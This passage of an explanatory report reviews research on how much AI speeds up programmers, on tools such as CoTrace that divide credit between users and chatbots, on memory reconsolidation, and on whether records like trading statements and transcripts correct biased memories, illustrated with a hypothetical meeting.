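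This result comes from experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025 (mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet), so it is weak evidence of how much time AI saves now. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported in February that tasks seemed to take less time with AI. The reduction was 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% for 47 new ones, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown.

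METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

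Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they rely on impressions that may be wrong. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, AI can save a lot of time on building a dashboard that has little value.

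METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or merely more cautious. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

It might seem that a log could settle the matter, but a speed-up is a comparison with work that nobody did. Becker and colleagues define the change in time as:

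(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI banned) − 1

When someone has used AI, a log can show at most how long the task took, not how long it would have taken without AI. Owen's chat log may show that the five options arrived within seconds, but not whether Nadia would have suggested texts a minute later anyway. Experiments can estimate the missing time by randomly allowing AI on some tasks and banning it on others. The two sets of tasks should be similar on average, so the time spent on those without AI can stand in for how long the others would have taken without it. This gives only an average and doesn't show how much time AI saved one programmer on one task.

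Even the time spent with AI is becoming harder to measure. Some programmers in METR's second trial did something else while a coding agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken them.

Logs are better at showing how work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity, up to October 2024, in the code editors of 800 programmers. Among the 400 who had taken up an AI assistant, characters typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 among those who hadn't. Monthly deletions grew by 102, compared with about 8. In a separate survey of 62 AI users, half said that AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code. They weren't the programmers in the logs, so their answers don't show that people failed to notice a change in their own editing. The increase in typing and deleting could also mean either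 that programmers were making more progress or that their work was getting messier.

### Can a log divide the credit?

A chat log contains everything the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, so it ought to be a good basis for dividing the credit between them. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for doing this, called CoTrace. It uses language models to break a conversation into small actions and to identify its goals. Each goal has an outcome, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and a set of requirements that a reader could mark as met or not met, such as a rest stop after lunch.

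CoTrace labels each action as shaping a goal or carrying it out, and scores its influence on each requirement. Directly stating or changing a requirement gets four or five points, while an action that only helped prompt it gets one to three. The tool then adds up the points for each side.

Suppose Owen had gone back to his chatbot after the meeting and typed, "Draft the texts. They must go only to people who live nearby." He would get five points for that requirement, and the chatbot would probably get no more than three for having suggested texts. If no other contributions were scored, Owen would get at least 63% of the credit for shaping the texts. Nadia, who thought of the restriction, would get none because she suggested it in the meeting, not in the chat.

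Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. AI's share of the work depended on what counted as a contribution. The models did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals and 96–99% of the work of carrying them out, depending on the type of task. They introduced 33% of the detailed requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A conference abstract for *I Didn’t Make the Micro Decisions* gives another figure, about 10% of goal-shaping "at the macro level", which seems to refer to the broadest goals.

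The AI's share of the requirements also depends on how much it tells the user. In simulated sessions, AI assistants contributed 24.5% of the requirements when they could act without comment and 42.9% when they had to send a message before using a tool. Kim and colleagues think the messages gave the assistants more chances to propose things. But CoTrace counts only stated goals, so an agent that makes a design decision without mentioning it would presumably get less credit than one that announces the same decision.

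Seeing this kind of analysis can change how people view their own contribution. Ten people planned a trip with a chatbot, rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale, and rated it again after looking at CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points on average, while their ratings of their contribution to shaping the goals rose by 0.2. One participant agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues warn that people may simply have moved their ratings towards the numbers they saw. Showing some participants deliberately wrong numbers would have helped test this.

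In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues suspect that creative professionals deceive themselves about AI's role. They analysed 120 interviews in which writers, photographers, musicians and others described how they used AI and then said who was driving the creative decisions. Some described handing over much of the work but still said things like "I am fully in charge". Nine professionals from similar fields read the descriptions without these claims and, on average, put AI's share at 32% for ideas and 24% for authorship.

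Vintar and colleagues say that their results only "weakly support" their suspicion, and even that may overstate the evidence. They had no logs and couldn't see the finished works. The judges also used different definitions of authorship. The design judge always put the AI's authorship at zero, reasoning that an AI can't legally be an author. And someone who supplied two-thirds of the ideas and made the final choices could fairly claim to be in charge.

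One freelance photographer used Photoshop's AI to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. AI did most of the editing, but the client had asked for the tape and the heart. A judge still gave AI 90% of the credit for both ideas and authorship. The photographer claimed to be driving the creative decisions "most of the time", which doesn't seem obviously wrong.

People can also feel that work is theirs while remembering correctly who did what. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. They received 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in their own networks, so the results are only suggestive. People tended to feel ownership when they had led the work or rewritten the output, and to lose it when they had only approved what the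 AI produced. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw. AI made the pictures for them, and one described the result as honouring their younger self. Both already knew that AI had drawn every picture, so they would learn nothing new from a log showing it.

Outside reviewers may also disagree about how to judge the work, even when they read the same log. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review two students' chatbot logs from the same assignment, first unaided and then with CoTrace. The reviewers largely agreed on how the students had used the chatbot, but one reviewer gave one of the students a 0, while the other kept that student's original grade of 100. A clear rule about which uses were allowed would probably have helped the reviewers more than a better log.

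## Does recalling an event make the memory open to change?

By the time the director asks whose idea the texts were, Nadia may have told the story of the meeting several times. If the theory of reconsolidation is right, what she sees or hears in the hours after telling it can become part of her memory, so it could matter whether she reads the transcript just after telling the story. The theory has good support from studies in rats, but researchers disagree about how far it applies to people's memories of events.

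### From recall to renewed storage

A new memory is fragile at first. Over the next few hours the brain makes proteins that help to build lasting connections between nerve cells, and the memory becomes stable. This is called consolidation, and researchers long assumed that it happened only once. In reconsolidation theory, something similar can happen again after recall:

1. A reminder, such as a question or a familiar room, brings the memory to mind.
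2. The memory becomes unstable, though not every reminder has this effect.
3. For a limited time, new information can alter the memory and some drugs can weaken it. Noël (2023), in *A critical perspective on updating drug memories*, puts the limit at about six hours.
4. The brain makes new proteins and stores the memory again, with any changes.

Researchers had explored this idea in the 1960s, but it attracted little attention until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux published *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* in 2000. They taught rats that a tone came with an electric shock to the feet. A day later the rats heard the tone again and froze, which showed that they remembered. The researchers then injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making proteins, into the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning fear. When these rats heard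 the tone on a later day, they froze less.

The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't just heard the tone, so it wasn't simply wiping out memories. It also did nothing when researchers injected it six hours after the tone. It worked whether the reminder came one day or 14 days after training, although a memory should have settled long before the fourteenth day. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the rats were still afraid four hours after the reminder and the drug, but had lost much of their fear by 24 hours. This suggests that the drug left the recalled memory intact for a while but stopped the brain from storing it again.

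Anisomycin is toxic to humans, so researchers who study people give them milder drugs or something new to learn after a reminder. They also can't directly observe whether a person's memory has become unstable, so they have to infer it from what the person remembers later.

### Objects from the wrong list

Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, looked for the same process in students' memories of an event. On a Monday, students learned 20 objects, including a balloon, a sponge and a teabag, as an experimenter took them out of a bag and put them one by one into a blue basket. On Wednesday, one group returned to the same room, where the same experimenter showed them the empty basket and asked what they had done with it, but stopped anyone who started naming objects. This group then learned 20 new objects. A second group learned the new objects in another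 room, with another experimenter and no mention of Monday. A third group had no Wednesday session.

On Friday, everyone tried to recall Monday's objects. The students who had seen the basket on Wednesday mixed in many of Wednesday's objects, but the others rarely did. All three groups recalled about the same number of Monday's objects, so the new objects had been added to the old ones without replacing them.

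Two more experiments narrowed down the explanation. When students recalled Monday's list on Wednesday, straight after learning the new one, they included few of the new objects, with or without the reminder. This fits a process that takes time. When students tried to recall Wednesday's list on Friday, they included only about one of Monday's 20 objects. If they were simply confusing the two lists, they should have made mistakes in both directions. In a follow-up, *Episodic memory reconsolidation*, the same team asked students which session each object came from. Those who had received a reminder gave the wrong session for objects from the second set, while the others made very few such errors.

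The 2007 experiments had only 12 students in each group, but the main result has held up. Parks, Mohawk and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with 132 people in *The time window of reconsolidation* (2022). They again found that a reminder led to more intrusions from the second list when the test came two days later, but not when it came the same day.

It is less clear that reconsolidation is the reason. Parks and colleagues discuss other researchers' objection that on Wednesday a student can reject a wrong object by thinking "no, I saw that today". By Friday this no longer works, so the intrusions might appear later even if the stored memory had not changed. The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because students who got the reminder learned both lists in the same room from the same person, while the others had a change of room and experimenter to help them keep the lists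 apart.

Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found another problem by varying people's mood. New material got into the old memory only when people were in the same mood at every session, including the final test. If the stored memory had changed, the new material should have turned up whatever mood people were in when they recalled it. They take this as support for a rival theory, in which people link new information to a recalled memory and later retrieve the two together if they are in the same state of mind.

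### A syringe becomes a stun gun

Chan and LaPaglia (2013), in *Impairing Existing Declarative Memory in Humans by Disrupting Reconsolidation*, tried to damage people's memories with false information instead of a drug. Fields (2013) describes the method in *Changing Your Mind*. Participants watched a 40-minute episode of the television thriller *24*, in which a terrorist disables a flight attendant with a syringe. Some then took a quiz that required them to recall details of the plot, while others played a computer game. Everyone then listened to an eight-minute recap with some facts changed, such as a stun gun in place of the syringe.

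Later, 17% of the people who had taken the quiz remembered the syringe, compared with 42% of those who had played the game. Chan told Fields that he hadn't believed the result at first. In further experiments, he and LaPaglia could produce the loss 48 hours after the memory formed, but only if the false recap came soon after the quiz. The false information also had to be about the same event, so a recap in which someone knocked out a flight attendant in a story about drug smuggling did not impair the memory.

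Some of the tests were designed to rule out the possibility that participants remembered both weapons and had merely forgotten which one was in the video. Participants had to say whether statements such as "The terrorist used a hypodermic syringe on the flight attendant" were true, and no statement mentioned the stun gun. In another version, they judged whether details were old or new. Someone who had only confused the sources should still have recognised the syringe as old, but people who had taken the quiz did worse on this test too.

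A quiz may cause at least some of this by showing people what to listen for. Someone who has just tried to remember how the terrorist disabled the flight attendant will probably notice when the recap gives the answer. Gordon and Thomas (2013), in *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm*, argue that recall makes misinformation more powerful in this way, by helping people learn it. If they are right, recall can do harm without making the old memory unstable.

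The effect may extend to memories of people's own lives. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, asked participants to recall experiences from their past and then memorise a story. A week later, they remembered the neutral experiences less well, but their memory of emotional ones was unaffected. Learning the story without first recalling the experiences had no such effect. This is consistent with reconsolidation, but it does not fit easily with Chan and LaPaglia's result, because a story learned in a laboratory is unlikely to have much to do with participants' own past.

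### Does it take a surprise?

People often recall things without obviously corrupting them, so the theory needs to explain why only some reminders make a memory unstable. A common answer is prediction error, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A surprise is a sign that the memory may be out of date, and a memory that still predicts events correctly doesn't need revising.

Some experiments with people support this. In *Differential Left Hippocampal Activation during Retrieval with Different Types of Reminders*, unpredictable reminders triggered the process and predictable ones did not. *Prediction Error and Memory Reactivation*, by Sinclair and Barense, reviews studies that used incomplete reminders, which lead people to expect something that then doesn't happen. An example would be a video that stops just before the ending.

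Too much surprise may also prevent the change. An experiment at the University of Amsterdam suggested that propranolol, a drug that lowers the heart rate, could weaken a fear memory after one surprise, but not after none or several. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later attempt at the same university failed to reproduce the result.

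The 91 participants learned that an uncomfortable shock followed one coloured pattern every second time it appeared and never followed another. The next day, they saw the first pattern once, twice or four times, without any shocks. Seeing it once shouldn't have surprised them, because they expected a shock only every second time. Seeing it twice should have surprised them once, and seeing it four times should have surprised them more than once. Everyone then took propranolol. A day later, the researchers measured how strongly people startled at a loud noise while looking at each pattern, since fear makes the startle stronger.

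The group with one surprise was no less afraid than the others. But the result is hard to interpret, because at the start of the final day none of the groups startled more at the dangerous pattern than at the safe one, mainly because people had begun to startle more at the safe one. People may also not have been surprised as intended, since the groups' expectations of a shock didn't fall afterwards. The researchers looked separately at 13 people in the one-surprise group whose expectations did fall, and found no sign of the effect.

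In *Better, worse, or different than expected*, Gerlicher, Verweij and Kindt (2022) reported a clearer failure to weaken a fear memory with propranolol, at the same university. They taught 60 people that a pattern always came with a shock to the wrist or, for some people, the ankle. The next day, 20 of them got the shock they expected, 20 got no shock, and 20 got it in the other place. All of them took propranolol. On the third day, the fear memory was intact in all three groups. Earlier work from the laboratory had suggested that missing an expected shock would be enough to make the memory open to change.

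Telling people to expect something new doesn't seem to help much either. Marinos, Simioni and Ashbaugh (2022), in *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*, tried this with 48 people and found no clear benefit, though their two measures of fear gave different patterns. They also cite a failed registered replication of a well-known experiment in which people relearned that a pattern was safe shortly after a reminder. (In a registered replication, researchers commit to their methods in advance.)

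These experiments measured fear of a shock, so they provide little direct evidence about Nadia's memory of who proposed what. They do show why the theory is hard to test. When an experiment fails, the theory's defenders can say that there was too little surprise, or too much, or that the memory never became unstable. Any of these may be true, but without a separate way to check for instability, researchers can't easily tell a badly designed test from a wrong theory.

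### When a reminder just helps

Most experiments on people's memories of events compare different groups, and a group that receives reminders may also approach the final test differently, for example by using the reminder to find the answers. Levy, Mika and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive*, avoided this by testing each person in every condition. People studied pictures of objects, then received a reminder for some of the pictures, competing pictures for others, both for others, and neither for the rest. In three experiments, a reminder never made the competing pictures more harmful to memory of the originals.

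Batashvili, Sheaffer and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design*, tried again with materials that might be more vulnerable. In their first experiment, 40 people learned pairs of pictures. On the second day, the researchers reminded them of some pairs, and interfered with some by showing one of the two pictures with a new partner. On the third day, people recognised 92% of the pairs they had been reminded of and 85% of the others. Interference did some harm, but people remembered pairs better after a reminder and interference than after interference alone, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

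The researchers then turned to short stories, which are more like real events. In the first of these experiments, with 52 people, reminders again improved recall. This experiment was a weak test of the theory, because the competing stories did not measurably harm recall even without a reminder. Batashvili and colleagues then ran another version with different reminders and competing stories, but a reminder did not make interference worse in any of the three experiments.

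Other results have failed to replicate too. In 2013, Wichert and colleagues reported that people remembered old pictures less accurately if, after a reminder, they studied new ones three times. FORRT's *Updating of episodic memories depends on the strength of new learning*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, from 2017, which found no substantial difference between learning new pictures after a reminder and learning them without one. Batashvili and colleagues also cite evidence of publication bias, meaning that experiments that seem to show reconsolidation are more likely to be published than those that don't.

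These failures don't directly contradict the experiments with the blue basket. Hupbach and colleagues found that a reminder led people to add new objects when they recalled the original set, but not that it made them forget old ones. Levy, Batashvili and their colleagues were looking for damage to the original memory, and mostly used tests in which such additions couldn't appear. So a reminder may help people keep what they already remember while making them more likely to add things that don't belong. Nadia could recall her meeting better after a reminder and still add a line from somewhere else.

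Recent work has not settled the question. *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation* (2025) found that raising people's arousal after recall impaired their later memory, depending on how strongly the brain had revived its original pattern of activity during recall. This supports the idea that the quality of recall matters, and might explain some of the failures. But *Rethinking Memory Impairments* (2025) argues that apparent memory loss is often a failure to retrieve something the brain still holds. *Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review of fear-related disorders, reports that propranolol gave encouraging results in healthy volunteers but mixed results in trials with trauma patients.

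### Has the memory changed, or only the answer?

If someone saw a syringe but later says "stun gun", the stored memory may have changed. They may also still have a memory of the syringe but be unable to retrieve it, or have both memories and confuse their sources. Or they may never have noticed the syringe, and the recap filled the gap. Their answer alone can't show which of these happened. *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory* reports experiments on memories distorted after a reminder, but notes that its results do not show whether one memory had changed or two were competing.

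The explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What happens to the original memory | Results that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsolidation | It changes in storage | New information has its effect only if it comes within hours of recall, and the effect takes time to appear |
| Confusion of sources | It survives beside the new one | Errors run both ways, and people make fewer when they think carefully about where each detail came from |
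| Competition | It survives but is harder to reach | The original returns in the right place or mood, or with a better cue |
| Better learning | It survives, while recall helps the person learn the new information | People who recalled the event first remember the new information better, even if it came after the six hours |
| A change in what people report | It survives, or was never there | Answers change at once, and change back if people must rely on only what they saw |

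The evidence so far doesn't point to a single explanation. The delay and the one-way errors in the basket experiments favour reconsolidation, while the effect of mood favours something like competition. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* argues that researchers have stretched reconsolidation too far, and that the two-list results could reflect how distinct two episodes are in time. More than one explanation could also be right, since a quiz might help someone learn a false detail well, and they might later forget where they heard it.

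Memory tests can provide evidence against overwriting more easily than they can prove it. If someone remembers the syringe when they rewatch the opening minutes of the episode, the brain must have kept that memory. If they still don't remember, the memory may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right cue.

### Reading the record after telling the story

Suppose Nadia tells the director on Monday afternoon that she came up with the texts. Ten minutes later she opens the transcript and sees that Owen read them out. On the reconsolidation account, telling the story made her recall the meeting, and the surprise of seeing Owen's name helps make that memory unstable. The memory should then change over the next day or so. If the director phones right after she finishes reading, Nadia may give the right answer, but only because she has just read it.

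The other accounts imply different outcomes. If Nadia confuses her sources, she might later say she remembers hearing Owen suggest the texts, when she is actually remembering the transcript. If the two memories compete, she might credit Owen for a few weeks and then drift back to her old story, perhaps among the friends she has always told it to. If recall only helps her learn, she should remember the transcript well because she had just committed to an answer when she read it. If only her report changes, she will name Owen at once while still picturing herself making the suggestion.

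Nadia probably couldn't keep her memory safe by reading the transcript a day after telling the story, outside the six hours, because the transcript is itself a reminder. Reading "The texts, but only to people who live close enough" would probably bring the meeting back to mind and start the process again, since hardly anyone reads a record of their own meeting without recalling it. Hupbach and colleagues make a similar point about misinformation experiments, in which a misleading question about an event probably also reminds people of it.

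The proposed process could change a memory whether the new information is true or false. Chan and LaPaglia's recap was false, and the objects in the basket experiments came from the wrong day. A wrong price in an AI summary could lead to an error in Nadia's memory, just as Owen's name in the transcript could lead to a correction.

If a memory changes only after a surprise, or prediction error, the summary that says "Nadia proposed texting local customers" should not change Nadia's memory, because it agrees with what she already believes. Reading it would be more like the reminders that improved people's memories in Batashvili's experiments, except that it would strengthen a mistake. A transcript that contradicted almost everything she remembered might not correct her memory either, if several surprises lead people to form a separate memory instead. This last point is a guess, because it rests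 on the Amsterdam result that failed to replicate.

None of these experiments used an AI record. The closest is a study of museum visits by St Jacques and Schacter, described in *Controlling unwanted memories*, a 2025 review. Visitors recalled their own tour by looking at photographs they had taken on it, then looked at photographs from a different tour. The review treats the results as support for the idea that personal memories can take in new material after recall. But the visitors weren't using the photographs to check what had happened. Experiments in which an AI system gives people false details don't by themselves show that recall opened a memory to change, because false details can enter a memory without that happening.

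A direct test would need people who had taken part in a recorded meeting. Some would recall the meeting and read a summary immediately afterwards, some would recall it and read the summary a day later, and some would read the summary without being asked to recall the meeting first. Half of the summaries would contain errors. The researchers would have to test memory immediately and again after a day or more, and ask separately what people remembered hearing and what they had read. Even then, the people who weren't asked to recall the meeting would probably do so as they read.

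## When does seeing a record correct a biased recollection?

Reading the transcript may change what Nadia tells the director and how she plans the next scheme, even if it doesn't change her memory of the meeting. Researchers can test for such effects without settling how memory works, by comparing people who have just checked a record with people who haven't. The best example involves investors, whose brokers keep an exact record of every trade.

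### Investors who opened their statements

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, ran three studies with people who invested their own money. In the first, 411 US investors named the two stock investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, for better or worse, and gave the return on each from memory. They then opened their trading statements and answered again. The two returns averaged 44.1% and 40.6% from memory, and 39.8% and 33.5% according to the statements.

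On average, the investors also expected to beat the market by 13 percentage points over the next 12 months. Those with more flattering memories expected to beat it by more and said they traded more often, which tends to cost private investors money. Walters and Fernbach mostly relied on participants' own reports of what the statements contained. They paid two participants to show them the documents, and both had reported their returns accurately.

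People could name different investments the second time, so the gap might have come from misremembered figures or from forgotten losses. The second study separated the two by having 144 investors try to recall their ten most important trades from the first half of 2020, then list the top ten from their statements and match up the lists. The investors made both kinds of error. For trades on both lists, they remembered returns as 4.4 percentage points too high on average. They also forgot 39.7% of their losing trades but only 29.9% of their winning ones. The average return was 29.6% from memory and 21.6% from the statements.

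People who overstated their returns were not noticeably more likely to forget their losses, but each error separately predicted overconfidence. Walters and Fernbach take this as a sign that memory affects confidence and not the reverse. If confidence led people to remember all their results too favorably, they argue, the same people should have made both errors. The argument is reasonable, but 144 people are too few to rule out a modest link between the two errors.

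The third study was an experiment. The researchers recruited 366 investors through online forums and randomly gave them one of two tasks. Some looked up the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2018 and wrote down the returns. The others looked up the two sectors in which they had held the most stock. (The paper's introduction describes the second group as reporting trades from memory, but the instructions it reproduces ask about sectors.)

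Investors who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the others. The researchers also said they would give some participants $500 to invest and asked how many trades a month they would want at $1 each. Those who had looked up their returns asked for 13.2 on average, and the others for 16.4. So writing down two returns reduced overconfidence by more than a third and planned trading by about a fifth.

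About 87% of each group said they had opened their statements, so opening the record was not enough. People had to look at the figures relevant to the question.

It is less clear whether the experiment corrected anyone's memory. Participants also recalled their total return for 2018 without looking it up, and those who had seen their two biggest results gave a lower figure (11.0% against 15.8%). But the researchers didn't compare these answers with the true totals, so the lower figure may not have been more accurate. Walters and Fernbach acknowledge that looking up returns may simply have deflated people or made it harder to brag. If so, an investor who looked up two big winners might have become more reckless. A third group, asked to recall the same two investments, would have helped separate these explanations.

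### Managers who heard their results every quarter

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found that managers who repeatedly learned how they had performed still remembered their past results too favourably and were overconfident about future ones. If seeing past results reduces overconfidence, these managers should have had little of it.

The managers each ran a store in a food and drink chain. Every quarter the company ranked them and paid a bonus based on the ranking, typically worth about 22% of their basic pay. It sent everyone a table with the ranks in the first column, and senior managers discussed the results with them. In late 2015, Huffman and colleagues asked managers to recall a rank they had learned roughly two months earlier. The managers couldn't check their phones, and earned $1.50 if their answer was within ten places of the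 correct rank.

Only about a fifth of the managers remembered their rank accurately. Another 56% remembered a rank that was too good, and 24% one that was too bad. The average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favour, in a company with about 300 shops. Managers at the very top remembered their ranks well. Errors were more common further down, and were mostly flattering even for managers in the middle, who could have erred substantially in either direction.

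Years of feedback made little difference. Of managers with up to two years' experience, 83% got their rank wrong, compared with 78% of those with more. Experienced managers were also no less overconfident about the next quarter. As with the investors, managers with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident.

The study had no comparison group of managers without feedback, so the managers might have been even more overconfident without the quarterly tables. But the tables clearly didn't leave them with an accurate memory of where they stood.

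### How bad news fades

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded over time.

Participants in Bonn took a short intelligence test and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. As in Prati and Saucet's experiments, they then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen people. "Good news" means having beaten at least two of them. People of the same ability could therefore get different news by chance, so the results are unlikely to just reflect worse memories among people who did badly. Some participants gave a second estimate in the same session, and others a month later. After a month, Zimmermann also asked separate groups to recall the feedback itself.

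| What Zimmermann measured | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate, same session | Up 11 points | Down 14 points |
| Change in estimate, a month later | Up 11 points | Down 4 points |
| The same, when people knew they would be asked again | Up 13 points | Down 16 points |
| Correct recall a month later, for €2 | 91% | 50% |
| Correct recall a month later, for €50 | 85% | 77% |

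About 20 minutes after hearing their results, all but one of the people in the €2 group could still repeat them, so people had taken the bad news in. A month later, a quarter of those with bad news chose the answer "I don't recall", compared with 4% of those with good news, even though any guess had some chance of winning €2 and "I don't recall" had none. When asked to describe the earlier session, people who had received bad news also mentioned fewer of the parts that involved the intelligence test, but remembered the unrelated parts about as well as everyone else.

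People went on remembering bad news when they knew they would need it. Zimmermann told one group straight after the feedback that they would have to judge their rank again in a month and could earn money by being accurate. They may have rehearsed the result or written it down. The €50 offer came as a surprise after a month, when it was too late to do either, and recall of bad news still improved. Zimmermann concludes that people had suppressed the memory but not erased it.

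The evidence for these two remedies is a little weaker than the rest. Zimmermann ran the announcement and €50 groups in October 2017 and compared them with groups from early 2016, so people weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later groups. But *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review by Amelio and Zimmermann (2022), describes a similar result from an investment experiment, in which people remembered too many of their gains until the reward for accuracy became large.

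Paying people to remember accurately doesn't always help. The same review describes a study by Müller that used more than ten years of survey data from Kenya. People went on to have more children than they had originally said they wanted, and when asked to recall that original number, they tended to overstate it. Paying them for accuracy improved their answers to neutral memory questions but not to this one.

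### Why the three results are compatible

The investors made their forecasts just after writing down their returns. The managers had seen their ranks two months earlier, and the researchers had stopped them from looking again. Zimmermann tested both short and long delays with the same kind of feedback, and bad news moved people's estimates by 14 points at first but by only 4 a month later. So seeing a record can correct someone's judgement at the time without leaving a memory that corrects their judgement a month later.

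On this reading, the investors would have drifted back towards their old confidence within weeks, but Walters and Fernbach didn't contact them again to check. This reading would also explain why seeing a new table every quarter helped the managers so little. Each table may have lowered their confidence for a while, but most of them later remembered better results than it showed.

The managers and Zimmermann's €2 group had little reason to try hard to remember accurately, since they didn't know the memory question was coming and the reward was small. The managers' rank affected their pay, but the company had already calculated the bonus, so misremembering the rank didn't reduce it.

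Memories may also drift for reasons other than a self-serving motive. In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 17,000 Chinese investors over six weeks and found that they remembered their past returns more favourably when the market had recently risen. They suggest that good returns today bring similar past returns to mind. Such an investor would feel most successful after shares had risen, which is a good reason to check the statement on the day of a trade rather than rely on having read it last month.

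### Making a correction last

People can't always have the record in front of them, so it helps if they remember the correction. They tend to remember it better when they were confident in the mistake, a pattern that Butterfield and Metcalfe described in 2001 and that is called the *hypercorrection effect*. In experiments on the effect, participants answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, and then see the right answers. Later they are more likely to remember a right answer if they had been confident in their wrong one. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) cites studies that found the effect in children, young adults and, to a lesser extent, older adults, on both immediate and delayed tests.

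Surprise may be part of the reason, as it may be in reconsolidation. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on learning, suggests that people remember a correction especially well when they were confident in their wrong answer. It also reports that telling people they are wrong does little good unless they see the right answer. Showing Nadia that Owen read out the texts as the third item on a list would probably be more useful than telling her "It wasn't you."

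Nadia is certain that she proposed the texts, so hypercorrection would make her a good candidate for a lasting correction. But being wrong about a quiz question seldom threatens anyone's self-respect. Zimmermann's participants cared about their intelligence, and they forgot bad news about it. Hypercorrection may therefore be weaker for memories that people have a reason to keep.

It also seems to help if the correction repeats the mistake. Experts used to warn against this because people are more inclined to believe things they have heard often, so repeating an error might make it seem true. More recent studies have not found that corrections backfire in this way. In *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (Wellons and Wahlheim, 2025), 52 students rated how true they thought a series of headlines were, some of them false. They then saw corrections. Some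 gave only the true headline, some gave the true headline labelled as true, and some showed the false headline labelled as false, followed by the true one labelled as true. Finally, the students rated the original headlines again.

The format that repeated the false headline reduced belief in it the most, and students were also most likely to remember confidently that it had been corrected. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the corrected detail soonest in this format, presumably because they had just seen which part was wrong. These effects were all measured soon after the corrections. But Wellons and Wahlheim also describe an earlier experiment that tested people immediately and again after a week or a month, and repeating the error worked best there too.

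Bringing the error back to mind carries a risk. In *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim (2022) found that recalling a false headline during a correction helped people who later remembered that there had been a correction. It could impair memory in those who forgot there had been one, because the false version had become more familiar.

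An AI notetaker could easily use this format. If Nadia typed in what she remembered, the software could show "You wrote that you suggested the texts" and, directly below, "At 13 minutes, Owen reads out the option of texting past customers", with a link to the recording. This should work better than sending her the whole transcript and leaving her to notice the contradiction herself. However, the evidence comes from headlines, not from people's memories of what they did.

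### Undoing a false memory without a record

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested whether people could be talked out of a false memory when no record exists. To create false memories, the researchers interviewed participants three times about childhood events, including plausible ones that hadn't happened, such as getting lost, and said that the participants' parents had supplied them all. In some interviews they did little more than this. In others, according to *Unringing the bell*, they also guided people to picture the event, praised any detail they came up with, and urged them to try harder. By the third interview, 27% of people in the gentler version and 56% in the pushier one had a false memory or at least believed that the event had happened.

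The researchers then tried two remedies. Without saying which events were false, they pointed out that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story instead of the event, and they explained that people who are repeatedly asked to remember something can develop false memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, where they had been after the first interview, and people's memories of true events were less affected. A year later, only 5% still had the false memories. But the researchers had told everyone the truth by then, so that result can't be attributed to the two remedies alone.

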